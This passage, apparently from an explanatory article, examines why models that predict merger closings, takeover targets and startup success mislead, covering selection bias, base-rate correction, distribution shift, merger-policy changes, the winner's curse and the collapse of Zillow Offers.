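In this example the bias is upward, and it is largest for the group the investor selected most strictly. Recording the quality of the demonstrations would not fully solve the problem, because the records would still contain no first-time founder who gave a poor demonstration and was funded.

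Public databases help a little, because they cover companies that many investors chose. But the unsuccessful companies in VCBench had all raised between $100,000 and $4 million, so founders whom every investor turned down are still missing. Chen and colleagues add that their sources, LinkedIn and the startup database Crunchbase, cover technology companies and publicly visible founders better than others.

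### What counts as success, and by when

A model learns to predict its label, which may differ from what the investor cares about. VCBench counts a founder as successful if the company sells or goes public at a valuation above $500 million, or raises more than $500 million. It counts a founder as failed if, within eight years of first raising money, the company has no sale, no public offering and no substantial further funding. A company sold for $100 million fits neither definition as written, so the label is of little use to an investor who would be happy with such a sale. Large fundraising also counts as success before any investor has been paid back, so a model trained on this label partly learns which founders other investors like.

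Merger labels involve similar choices. If the label is 1 for a deal that closes and 0 for any other, a deal displaced by a higher bid counts as a failure. The model will then predict a low chance of closing for deals whose targets attract rival bidders, although a trader who holds the target's shares would welcome a higher bid.

The eight-year limit also causes right-censoring, which means that some outcomes have not happened yet when data collection ends. Chen and colleagues describe eight years as the median time to a major outcome, which would mean that roughly half of the eventual successes take longer. Most of the companies in VCBench started between 2010 and 2018, and those from 2018 were less than eight years old when the paper appeared in 2025. Any feature that is more common among recent founders will therefore look worse than it is. A model can't allow for a company's age, because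 Chen and colleagues removed dates from the profiles to make the founders harder to recognise.

The delay is shorter in merger data. Tanna and colleagues include only deals marked as completed or withdrawn, which leaves out deals still pending when the data ends. The last months of such a sample therefore contain mostly deals that were settled quickly, and deals with long regulatory reviews are less likely to appear.

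### Too few comparable deals

Even perfect records may hold only a handful of deals like the new one. If 14 of 20 comparable deals closed, the estimated chance of closing is 70%. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate typically varies by luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way runs from 50% to 90%, too wide for most decisions. Halving the error takes four times as many deals, so an error of 5 points needs about 80 and one of 2.5 points about 320. These figures assume that the deals are independent.

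Even if all 20 deals in a record closed, the true closing rate could still be 86%, because at that rate all 20 would close about one time in twenty. Twenty deals are therefore too few to assure the trader who needs a rate of 94.5% that the true rate is that high.

Even a large database can have too few examples to answer a specific question. *Fifty years of research on takeover target prediction* (Tunyi, 2021) describes Powell's 2004 attempt to predict hostile and friendly bids separately. The training data had 9,891 firm-years, each covering one British company in one year, but some years had no hostile targets.

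When a modeller searches many small groups of deals for striking closing rates, as with the hostile shipping bids, the resulting forecasts are usually too extreme. This bias comes from selecting the striking rates, since small samples alone don't push an estimate in any particular direction.

### Takeover prediction and the base rate

When an outcome is rare, researchers are tempted to build samples that contain more of it. The best example is research that tries to predict which companies will receive a takeover bid. Such predictions are attractive because a target's shares rise by 20% or more when a bid is announced, according to studies in Tunyi's review. But bids are rare. If 3% of companies receive one in a year, a random sample of 80 will contain two or three targets, too few to learn from. Early researchers therefore collected equal numbers of targets and non-targets. Stevens's 1973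 study, for example, had 40 of each.

Like the reweighted merger records, such a sample gives the model the wrong base rate, here 50%, so its probabilities are far too high. The correction is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $q$ is the model's output, $s$ the share of targets in the training sample and $\pi$ their share in the market, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

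$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{s/(1-s)}$$

An output of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of a bid in a half-and-half sample are 1 to 1, so with a true rate of 3% the corrected odds are 4 × 3/97, or about 0.124, which is a probability of 11%. The model's output would have to exceed 97% for a bid to be more likely than not.

The correction assumes that the targets in the sample are typical of all targets and the non-targets are typical of all non-targets. Matching can break this assumption. If a researcher picks each non-target to match the size of a target, the model can't learn how size affects the chance of a bid, and adjusting the odds won't restore that information.

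In 1986 the accounting researcher Krishna Palepu published an influential critique. According to Tunyi, Palepu objected to training models on equal numbers of targets and non-targets without correcting for the imbalance with real life, choosing arbitrary cut-off points for calling a company a target, and testing models on equal numbers of each. Testing this way hid how badly the models would do in practice. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of targets and wrongly flags 20% of non-targets. In a test with 100 of each, 80 of the 100 companies it flags are targets. Among 1,000 companies with 30 targets, it flags 24 targets and 194 non-targets, so only 11% of the companies it flags are targets.

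Palepu's own model avoided these mistakes but had little explanatory power. When he applied it to companies it had not been trained on, it picked 625 of them as likely targets. Powell and Yawson report in *Are Corporate Restructuring Events Driven by Common Factors?* that the real targets on his list earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what the market would explain), but that the many wrong picks reduced the gain on the whole list to zero.

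Powell got a similar result in 2001 with British companies. He trained a model on 471 targets and 471 non-targets and chose a cut-off meant to give a shorter list with a higher share of real targets. Of the 216 companies the model picked for 1996, 7 (3.2%) received a bid. If the market rate was near 3%, a random list would have done about as well. Danbolt, Siganos and Tunyi (2016), in *Abnormal Returns from Takeover Prediction Modelling*, report that the list's return was 11.0% below the market, or 4.0% below after adjusting for company size.

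Powell and Yawson attribute some of the false alarms to the label "not a target", which covers healthy companies as well as those about to go bankrupt, lay off staff or sell divisions. Companies in trouble often have the poor performance and heavy debts that predict takeovers in the models. When Powell and Yawson gave these events separate labels, their model misclassified fewer bankrupt companies and companies with layoffs as targets. Such errors matter to investors because shares in a bankrupt company can lose all their value.

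Some later studies did find abnormal returns. Danbolt and colleagues found significant ones after screening predicted targets by size, debt and liquidity to remove companies in distress. This screening is a plausible improvement because it addresses a known source of losses, but Tunyi, who worked on the study, notes that it did not solve the models' poor accuracy on new data. Other positive results are weaker. In 2009, Brar and colleagues reported profits from European targets, but they tested their model on the same sample they had used to build it. Also in 2009, Cremers and colleagues reported annual abnormal returns of up to 7.95%, but the returns were about as high when they excluded the companies that actually received bids, which means the returns did not come from predicting takeovers successfully.

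Beckenstrater also reports a profitable portfolio, built from the most confident predictions of several machine-learning models. Mergers make up about 0.5% of the thesis's observations. At that rate, if a model trained on half mergers and half non-mergers gave an uncorrected 80% chance of a merger, the actual chance would be about 2%. The portfolio test covers only January 2018 to August 2019, so it is hard to tell skill from luck.

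Investment banks have had the same difficulty. In tests on past data from 2001 to 2007, Morgan Stanley's worldwide index of likely targets returned 17.1% a year, against 0.5% for a broad market index. In live use from 2007 to 2013 it lost 1.5% a year while the market index lost 0.9%. Tunyi concludes that practitioners' models predict no better than academic ones.

### From a founder benchmark to the market

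VCBench has a milder form of the same base-rate problem. Of its 9,000 founders, 810 (9%) succeed, compared with 1.9% in the market. Chen and colleagues estimate that the population they sampled includes 45,000 American startups of the period. At 1.9%, about 855 of those would be successes. If both figures are right, the dataset contains nearly all the successes but less than a fifth of the failures.

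GPT-4o scored best of the nine language models tested on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. Its precision was 29.1% and its recall 16.2%. For every 1,000 founders in the dataset, 90 succeed, and GPT-4o flags 14.6 of them. Its precision implies that it flags about 50 founders in all, so it wrongly flags about 35.5 of the 910 who fail, a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

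Of 1,000 founders in the market, only 19 succeed. If GPT-4o still catches 16.2% of successes and wrongly flags 3.9% of failures, it finds 3.1 successes and raises 38.3 false alarms. Its precision falls to 7.4%, but that is 3.9 times the market's base rate, up from 3.2 times the base rate in the dataset. The same calculation gives the following approximate results for three other models.

| Model | Founders flagged out of 9,000 | Recall | Precision at 9% | Precision at 1.9% |
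|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 3.0% | 59.1% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 4.3% | 53.7% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 450 | 16.2% | 29.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4,440 | 69.1% | 12.6% | 2.7% |

DeepSeek-V3's precision is the most impressive figure but also the least certain. Chen and colleagues split the founders into six groups, and the results for each group imply that the model flagged only 42 people in total, 24 of them correctly. Its precision ranged from 42% to 83% in five of the groups, and it flagged nobody in the sixth.

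All the market figures are calculated using the true-positive and false-positive rates from the dataset, which may not hold in the market. The definitions leave out companies sold for $100 million, whose founders may look much like the successful ones. If so, a model would flag many of them, and its precision for the $500 million outcome would be lower than the table shows. The dataset also under-represents founders with sparse profiles, and if models rarely flag them, the true precision would be higher.

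Chen and colleagues compare the models with leading venture firms, whose choices succeed 5.6% of the time, and with the startup programme Y Combinator, at 3.2%. GPT-4o's 7.4% would beat both. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that venture firms don't choose from the whole market. The firms decide which founders to consider, and competition and reputation limit which deals they can get. A model can flag a founder in a dataset whether or not that founder would accept the investment.

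## How a new deal can differ from the training data

Records of past deals can be complete and correct and still mislead, because deals may change after the records end. Researchers describe such changes by splitting up the probability that a deal has features $X$ and outcome $Y$, which they can do in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

In the first version, $P(X)$ is the mix of features, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of each outcome given the features. In the second, $P(Y)$ is the base rate, and $P(X \mid Y)$ describes what closed deals and failed deals typically look like.

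### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the features (also called covariates), $P(X)$, changes, but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training deals are in biotechnology and that 40 of them closed. Next year 300 of 1,000 new deals are in biotechnology, and they close as often as before. What the model learned is still as true as it was, but its 80% estimate for the sector has a standard error of almost 6 points, and any mistake in that estimate now affects 30% of the forecasts instead of 5%. A very simple model may also be unable to fit every sector well. Training then favours the sectors with the most records, so the model may predict poorly on the new mix.

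In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. Take the invented deals from the first section, where 84% close, and imagine a bad year in which only 70% do. Hostile bids still make up 4.8% of the deals that close and 37.5% of those that fail. Of 1,000 new deals, about 146 are hostile, and 33 of those (23%) close. The other bids close 78% of the time. The model still predicts 40% for hostile bids and 89% for the others, so its predictions are too high for both groups. The odds of closing have fallen by the same factor for both, as in the base-rate correction for takeover samples. A logistic regression would need a new starting value, 1.27 instead of 2.08, but its weight of −2.48 for hostility would still be right.

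In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For example, a regulator might begin to block mergers between competitors that it used to clear, so that the share that close falls from 88% to 60%, while other deals close at the same rate as before. The old records of such mergers reflect a policy that no longer exists. Label shift also changes $P(Y \mid X)$, but in such a regular way that one number corrects it. People usually keep the term concept shift for less regular changes.

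Pure label shift makes most sense in medicine, where the illness produces the symptoms. A deal's features come before its outcome, and for pure label shift to hold, a bad year would have to cut every deal's odds by the same factor. But a credit freeze, for example, would probably hurt bids that depend on borrowed money more than other bids.

The overall closing rate doesn't reliably show which shift has happened. If hostile bids rose from 10% to 30% of all deals and each type of bid closed as often as before, the closing rate would fall from 84% to 74% through covariate shift alone. The rate can also stay steady because changes cancel out. It barely moved after 2019 in Karatas and Hirsa's records, but each kind of deal may not have kept its old chance of closing. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, expect an unknown mixture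 of all three kinds of shift in almost every real case, and Holzinger and Colletti likewise describe changes over time as usually mixed.

### Odd deals and missing facts

These are all changes in a population of deals, so one unusual deal is not evidence of any of them. If a government owns part of the target in one bid out of 500, a modeller should expect about two in the next 1,000. The model may do badly on those two because it has seen so few like them, but the held-out test still indicates its average error over all deals. Twenty such bids in the next 1,000 would suggest that the mix of deals has changed.

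A model's data can also lack a fact that decides a deal. Suppose the target's founder has enough votes to block a sale and has told friends she will never agree to one. The model gives the bid an 89% chance, but the real chance is close to zero. The 89% may still be calibrated, because 11% of similar deals in the records failed, some for reasons that were also missing from the data. Somebody who knows about the founder should ignore this forecast but has no reason to distrust the others. If such founders became more common among deals with the same recorded features, that would be concept shift, as it was when the leading advisers began to accept harder work.

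### Outside the range of the records

A new deal may be worth 80 billion dollars when every deal in the training data was worth between 1 and 20 billion. A decision tree compares a deal's value with cut-offs, which all lie within the range of the training data. If the highest cut-off is 12 billion and 77% of the training deals above it closed, the tree predicts a 77% chance of closing for a deal of 13 billion and for one of 80 billion. Gradient-boosted trees also use such cut-offs, so their predictions stop changing once the value exceeds the largest in the training data.

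A logistic regression extends its line instead. With a starting value of 2.2 and a weight of −0.05 per billion dollars, it predicts 90% for a deal of 1 billion, 77% for one of 20 billion and 14% for one of 80 billion. Using the logarithm of the deal's value would have been just as reasonable. A logarithmic model with the same predictions at 1 and 20 billion would stay within five percentage points of the first model between those values, but it would predict 68% at 80 billion.

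The forecasts for the new deal are therefore 77%, 14% and 68%, and we can't tell from the records which is best, because the held-out deals also go no higher than 20 billion. Each model outputs a single probability, which looks the same whether the training data included 500 similar deals or none. Even a forecast near 50% means only that about half of such deals should close, not that the deal is unusual.

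Checking each feature against its range in the training data would catch the deal of 80 billion, but it would miss a new combination of familiar features. For example, hostile bids, payments in shares and state-owned buyers might each be common in the data even if no past deal combined all three.

### A limit on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived the best-known guarantee for a model that moves to a new population, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ for the share of wrong answers that rule $h$ gives on the population behind the training data, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for its share on the new one. Then

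$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on old deals, which one can estimate from held-out records. The second measures how much the old and new populations differ, as measured by the predictions of this family of rules. Any two rules in the family disagree on some fraction of old deals and some fraction of new ones. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. Calculating it requires the deals' features but not their outcomes. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of old-deal error and new-deal error that any single rule in the family can achieve. It is large if no rule in the family works well on both.

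To prove the formula, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong about a new deal, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on new deals. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old deals by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. On old deals, the two disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these bounds gives the formula.

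The hostile-bid rule from the first section, which is wrong for 14% of the invented deals, shows how loose the limit is. If hostile bids rise from 10% to 30% of the total and nothing else changes, the rule's true error becomes 19.8%. With hostility as the only feature, two rules can disagree only about hostile bids, only about other bids, or about all of them, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the change in the share of hostile bids, 0.20. The same rule is the best on both populations together, so $\lambda$ is the sum of its two errors, 0.14 + 0.198, or about 0.34. The formula then guarantees an error of at most 68%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Much of the excess comes from $\lambda$, which counts the ordinary unpredictability of deals twice, even though only the share of hostile bids has changed.

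The second term can be larger for more flexible models, because they can represent more rules. Suppose all the old deals are worth less than 20 billion dollars and all the new ones more. A flexible enough model can represent two rules that agree on every deal below 20 billion and disagree on every deal above it. The second term is then 1, so the upper limit on the error is at least 100%.

Calculating $\lambda$ requires outcomes from the new population, even when the two populations look alike. The formula is still useful because it shows that a close match between old and new features doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If the best rule has changed, $\lambda$ may be large no matter how small $d$ is.

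### Why new deals without outcomes are not enough

Without outcomes from the new deals, no method can detect every change in how features relate to outcomes unless it makes further assumptions. Suppose companies announce 100 mergers with direct competitors, and the features look exactly like those of past mergers, of which 90% closed. If the regulator judges them as before, 90 will close. If it has changed its policy without announcing it, 50 will close. The data available on the day of the announcements are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the old records and the new features must give the same forecast in both. A forecast of 90% would be right in the first case but 40 points too high in the second. A forecast of 70% would be wrong by 20 points in either case, and no other forecast guarantees a smaller error.

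A modeller can detect covariate shift by comparing the new features with the old ones column by column. The new features can also be used to estimate the new base rate, but only if the modeller assumes pure label shift. In the bad year described above, 14.6% of new bids were hostile. If hostile bids still make up 4.8% of closed deals and 37.5% of failed ones, the closing rate must be 70%. But a modeller who assumes covariate shift would keep the old closing rates of 40% for hostile bids and 89% for the rest, and conclude from the same 14.6% that 82% of the new deals will close, which fits the features equally well.

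A feature that reacts to news can help. If traders notice that the regulator has become stricter, targets' shares will trade further below the offer price, so a deal's data will differ from what it would have been before the change. A model that uses the market-implied probability, like that of Jajal and colleagues, would then lower its forecasts. But this helps only to the extent that traders have noticed the change, and a buyer who hopes to profit from a forecast needs it to be better than the market's.

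### Which shifts occur in real data

The most direct evidence on how common each shift is comes from records about people and traffic. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined five tabular datasets from the American census and from traffic measurements. The researchers trained models in one place or year and tested them in another. To find out why accuracy fell, they compared each model's accuracy on the two populations, using cases whose features were common in both. Unfamiliar features can't explain a drop in accuracy on those cases, so they attributed that part of the fall to concept shift and the rest to covariate shift.

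The table gives their results for seven pairs of populations. The last column covers 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. It shows how much of the variation in the models' accuracy on the new population is explained by their accuracy on the old one.

| Task and change of population | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
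| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health cover, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health cover, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair artificially to produce covariate shift, because they found so little of it in natural changes of place. Accuracy fell by more than eight points in 169 pairs. They attribute the fall mainly to concept shift in 80% of these pairs in one passage and 87.2% in another, apparently using slightly different counts. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 revision by Liu, Wang and colleagues, still found that concept shift was the most common kind.

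The researchers suspect that missing features cause the concept shift. A photograph contains nearly everything a person needs to name the object in it, but a census record leaves out much of what determines an income, and the missing factors differ from place to place. Deal records also leave out relevant factors, as the adviser example showed, so concept shift is a serious possibility for them too. But the only natural change over time in the table was mostly covariate shift. That is the closest comparison for someone using old American deals to predict new ones, but it covers only one pair of years, so the evidence is weak.

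In the study by Reddy and colleagues described earlier, held-out results were good enough to pick the better model for a new population. The last column of the table suggests that choosing a model this way is fairly safe under covariate shift but much less safe under concept shift. In the road-accident data, a model's accuracy in California was almost unrelated to its accuracy in Oregon.

TableShift, a collection of 15 yes-or-no tasks assembled by Gardner and colleagues, does not necessarily contradict this. Across its tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy on the old and new populations had a correlation of 0.81, but pooling the tasks raises the correlation because some are easier than others on both populations. Liu and colleagues compare models within one pair of populations at a time, which is closer to the choice an investor faces.

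In TableShift, accuracy fell by between 1.25 percentage points, for predicting incomes in other regions of the United States, and 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer the next question correctly. In one of the few financial tasks, predicting whether borrowers would repay credit secured on their homes, accuracy fell by 22.6 points for borrowers whose external risk ratings differed from those in the training data. These figures don't show how often models fail, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in which accuracy changed significantly.

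They also found that accuracy fell most where the base rate had changed most. The old accuracy and the change in base rate together explained 99% of the variation in the new accuracy. This does not show that label shift caused the drop, since covariate shift and concept shift can also change the base rate. Part of the link may also be arithmetic. When the closing rate falls from 84% to 70%, the accuracy of always predicting closing falls by the same amount, even though that rule contains no learned patterns that could go out of date.

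### When the new cases are harder

A fall in accuracy over time can also mean that outcomes have become harder for anyone to predict. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate this from a failure to keep up. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy in year $\tau$ of a model trained on data from year $t$, they calculate

$$\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

which compares the old model with one trained on the later year itself. In the yearbook portraits, which Holzinger and Colletti also used, one model's accuracy around 1970 was 99% on portraits from its own period but only 77% on later ones. That looks like a bad failure to generalise. Yet the model kept about 90% of the achievable accuracy, which implies that even models trained on the later portraits managed only about 86%. So roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder pictures and 9 from an outdated model.

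The Brier score allows the same calculation for deals. Suppose a model forecasts an 84% chance of closing for every deal, and in a turbulent year only 65% close. Its score worsens from 0.134 to 0.264. The best single forecast for that year, 65%, would have scored 0.228, so the outdated forecast accounts for only 0.036 of the deterioration, and retraining could remove no more than that. The other 0.093 arises because outcomes were less certain that year.

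Iovine and colleagues go further and suggest that many apparent failures to generalise over time are really slow but effective adaptation. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the data became harder to predict. On satellite photographs, the models kept only 43% to 80% of the achievable accuracy on average, so much of the decline there was a real failure to generalise. The model with the highest accuracy in its own period kept 63%, in line with Holzinger and Colletti's finding that the most accurate models often decline fastest. The method also needs a good model for every later year. A single year of deals may contain too few failures to train one, and a weak comparison model would make the old model look better than it is.

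### Changes in who gets acquired

Studies of takeover targets are the best place to look for concept shift in deal data, because researchers have fitted similar models to several decades. The two main theories of why companies become targets, as described by Tunyi, also give reason to expect it. In one, buyers replace bad managers, and in the other, they look for underpriced shares. If the first motive is common in one decade and the second in the next, how well poor profits and a low share price predict takeovers will differ between the two decades.

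Hunter and Komis (2006), in *The Determinants of Merger and Acquisition Activity in the United Kingdom*, tested for such a change. Their data cover 96 bidders, 161 targets and 170 companies not involved in any takeover, from five British industries. They compared 1982–85 with 1986–90 because Britain deregulated its financial markets in 1986. For each question, they fitted one logistic regression to all the years and another in which every weight could change in 1986. The second model always fits at least as well as the first, so they tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain.

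The test statistic for the model that distinguishes bidders from targets was 15.0. If the model were stable, the statistic would exceed 12.6 in 5% of cases and 16.8 in 1% by chance. Hunter and Komis therefore accept stability at the 1% level, though the more usual 5% level would reject it. When they let the starting value differ between the periods, they found no significant evidence of any other change. In a logistic regression, label shift changes only the starting value. Here, the change may only reflect different proportions of bidders and targets in the two samples.

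For telling targets from uninvolved companies, the statistic was 18.9, just above the 1% limit of 18.5. Most of the change was in the weight on long-term debt and preference shares as a fraction of total assets, which went from −7.32 to −0.91. In the earlier period, an increase of ten percentage points in that fraction cut a company's odds of being a target by about half, and in the later period by only 9%. A different base rate can't produce that pattern. The earlier weight has a standard error of 2.5, so the true change may have been much smaller.

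Hunter and Komis nevertheless conclude that behaviour did not differ substantially, because all the signs stayed the same and a second method, designed only to classify as many companies as possible correctly, gave similar results in both periods. But the statistical test for that method relies on an approximation that they conjecture but do not prove. Their conclusion also seems too reassuring for prediction. Compared with an otherwise identical debt-free company, one with 30% debt had 11% of the odds of becoming a target under the old weight and 76% under the new one. An investor still using the old model in 1988 would have dismissed many plausible targets.

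American evidence is more ambiguous. Meador, Church and Rayburn (1996), in *Development of Prediction Models for Horizontal and Vertical Mergers*, studied companies acquired between 1981 and 1985. In mergers between competitors, companies with fast sales growth were more likely to be targets, whereas Palepu had found the opposite for the 1970s. It is unclear whether the relationship really reversed. The later result was significant only at the 10% level, in a model with 23 features, and about two of those would be expected to pass that test by chance. In addition, Palepu measured growth differently and did not restrict his sample to mergers between competitors.

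The change in the types of merger is better established. According to Meador and colleagues, more than 75% of mergers in the 1960s were conglomerate, joining unrelated businesses. In the 1980s, most were between competitors, or between suppliers and customers. If the records list the type of merger, this is covariate shift, because a model can learn a separate pattern for each type and only the mix changes. If they don't, companies with the same recorded features have a different chance of a bid in each decade, which is concept shift.

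Meador and colleagues also tested their model for mergers between competitors on companies from 1986 and 1987. It correctly identified 19 of the 22 companies that merged but only 3 of the 10 that did not. That is 22 correct out of 32 (69%), the same as predicting a merger for every company. The model had classified 78% of its training companies correctly. This drop is not enough to show a shift between the two periods, because a model with 23 features and only 78 training companies is likely to overfit, which would lower its accuracy on new companies even if nothing in the world had changed.

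The same doubt applies to cut-off points. *The Prediction of Australian Takeover Targets*, a University of Sydney thesis by Arnull-Almond, cites Powell's finding that the cut-off with the highest share of real targets in one period was not the best in a later one. The thesis presents this as instability over time, but overfitting to the first period would have the same effect.

### A change in merger policy

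American merger policy gives an example of a rule that changed while the recorded features stayed the same. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which review large mergers, measure a market's concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. Under their *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (2010), they presumed that a merger between competitors was harmful if it raised this index by more than 200 points to above 2,500. Their *Merger Guidelines* (2023) lowered these thresholds to 100 and 1,800.

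In a market with shares of 30%, 25%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%, a merger of the two smallest companies would raise the index by 160 points to 2,218. In 2015 the agencies might have looked closely at such a deal, but they would not have presumed harm. Under the 2023 guidelines they do, and the companies have to rebut the presumption. A model trained on deals from 2011 to 2022 would have learned how mergers like this one fared under the old thresholds. The new thresholds outlasted the government that introduced them. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the trade commission's new chairman, told its staff that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

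Older records may not be a better match, even though the 1992 guidelines also used thresholds of 100 and 1,800. The agencies presented the looser figures of 2010 as closer to what they were already doing, so their written policy in the 1990s was probably stricter than their practice. Practice may also differ from the 2023 guidelines, which state how the agencies intend to judge mergers but do not bind the courts. Companies may also respond by not proposing the deals most at risk. The new thresholds are therefore a good reason to suspect concept shift, but only the outcomes of later deals can show how large it is.

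A recorded field can also lose its meaning when official practice changes. Companies that report a large merger must usually wait 30 days before completing it, but the antitrust agencies used to end the wait early for many harmless deals. They suspended this practice in February 2021 and resumed it only in 2025. Suppose that half of all deals used to get early clearance, and that 95% of those closed, compared with 73% of the rest. A model that uses early clearance as a feature would learn that a deal still waiting on day 30 has a 73% chance of closing. During the suspension, harmless deals had to wait too, so the model would have forecast 73% for every deal, even if 84% of them still closed.

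## When acting on predictions changes which deals are made

The changes described so far came from outside, such as a regulator tightening its policy. A buyer who acts on a model's predictions can also change which deals are made, even if the market otherwise stays the same. The buyer makes the offers, but sellers decide which to accept, and rival buyers can bid more. The completed deals therefore tend to be the ones where the model's errors cost the buyer most, rather than a random sample of the deals it evaluated.

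### The winner's curse

Suppose a company uses a model to value houses and offers every owner exactly the model's valuation. The valuations are right on average, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 5% of a house's true value. The owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers at or above that value.

Half of the owners receive an offer that is too low and refuse it. The other half accept, and the average error $e$ on their houses is

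$$E[e \mid e \ge 0] = 5\% \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 4.0\%$$

So the company overpays by about 4% on average, although its model has no bias. Economists call this the winner's curse. A test on held-out houses would not reveal it, because the test would include houses of both kinds and the errors would cancel out.

Even if each owner has only an estimate of the house's value, as noisy as the model's and independent of it, the company overpays by 2.8%. Competition increases the overpayment. When two companies with equally accurate, independent models bid for the same house and the owner takes the higher offer if it is high enough, the winner overpays by 4.5% on average. With five bidders, the average is about 6%. Real rivals train their models on many of the same past sales, so the models share some errors and the increase is smaller.

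Lower offers reduce the overpayment but don't eliminate it. If the company offers 5% less than each valuation, only 16% of owners accept, and it still overpays them by 2.6% on average. The business can work only if some owners will take less than their house is worth, for example to avoid months of viewings. If every owner would give up 5% for a quick sale, half would accept the same offers, and the company would pay an average of 1% less than the houses' true value. But if the standard deviation of the model's errors were 7%, it would overpay by 0.6%.

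Company acquisitions carry the same risk. A target's board has more information about the company's orders and legal troubles than a model based on published accounts, and it can reject any bid below what it thinks the company is worth. Buyers usually narrow this information gap by inspecting the target's books before they commit. A house buyer who promises an offer within days gives up much of that protection.

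### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. Owners filled in a form on the site and could sell within days, according to The Basis Point, an industry blog. If they turned down Zillow's offer, the company could refer them to a local agent and charge the agent for the introduction. Zillow renovated and resold the houses it bought. The business relied on the company's predictive pricing tool, Fortune (2021) reported. The industry calls such companies iBuyers.

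According to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to regulators, the company's published house valuations had a median error of 2.65% for houses listed for sale and 7.26% for others. If the errors were normally distributed, the standard deviations would be about 4% and 11%. But Zillow also had to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, managers wrote that they had wanted Zillow to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". They had aimed to keep the return on each house within two percentage points of breaking even, and had tested the plan on historical data and in simulations.

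In the second quarter of 2021 the return was 5.76%, well above that target. Zillow had profited from rising house prices between purchase and resale (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Managers had been trying to bring the return down. On an August call, Zillow (2021) told investors that it had made its offers stronger and that many more owners were accepting them. It expected the return on its coming purchases to move towards the target in the second half of the year.

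Purchases then grew quickly. Zillow bought a record 3,805 houses in the second quarter of 2021 and sold 2,086, according to its *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021). In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 18 October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming its limited capacity to renovate and process houses. On 2 November it decided to close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

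In its results that day, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. That is about $30,000 for each of the roughly 10,000 houses it owned. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had already agreed to buy.

This forecast was also wrong, but in the other direction. Zillow (2022) reported that resale prices had been higher than expected and that fourth-quarter write-downs were only $93 million. It still lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each of the 8,353 houses it sold that quarter, or 6.2% of the revenue from them. For the whole year, the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax on revenue of $6.0 billion. Write-downs of $408 million account for less than half of that loss. The same division had lost $320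 million in 2020, when it sold only 5,337 houses, so it was unprofitable well before the forecasts failed.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, mainly blamed the forecasts. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) quotes him calling the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible". On the November call, Zillow (2021) contrasted the second quarter's gain of 5.76% with an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton declined to blame the pandemic, arguing that it would be naive to expect no more disruptions. The business needed to grow to make steady profits, and with errors of this size, growth would have tied up too much capital. He also cited a backlog of houses to renovate and the fact that only about 10% of the owners who seriously sought an offer ended up selling to Zillow.

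### Why Zillow lost money

The errors went both ways, which fits Barton's explanation. The winner's curse always pushes a buyer towards overpaying, so it can't explain a large gain in the spring, although rising prices may have hidden its effect. A change over a few months in the price of houses with the same recorded features is concept shift, and it affected Zillow's rivals too. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* (2021) found that the median markup on houses resold by iBuyers fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third.

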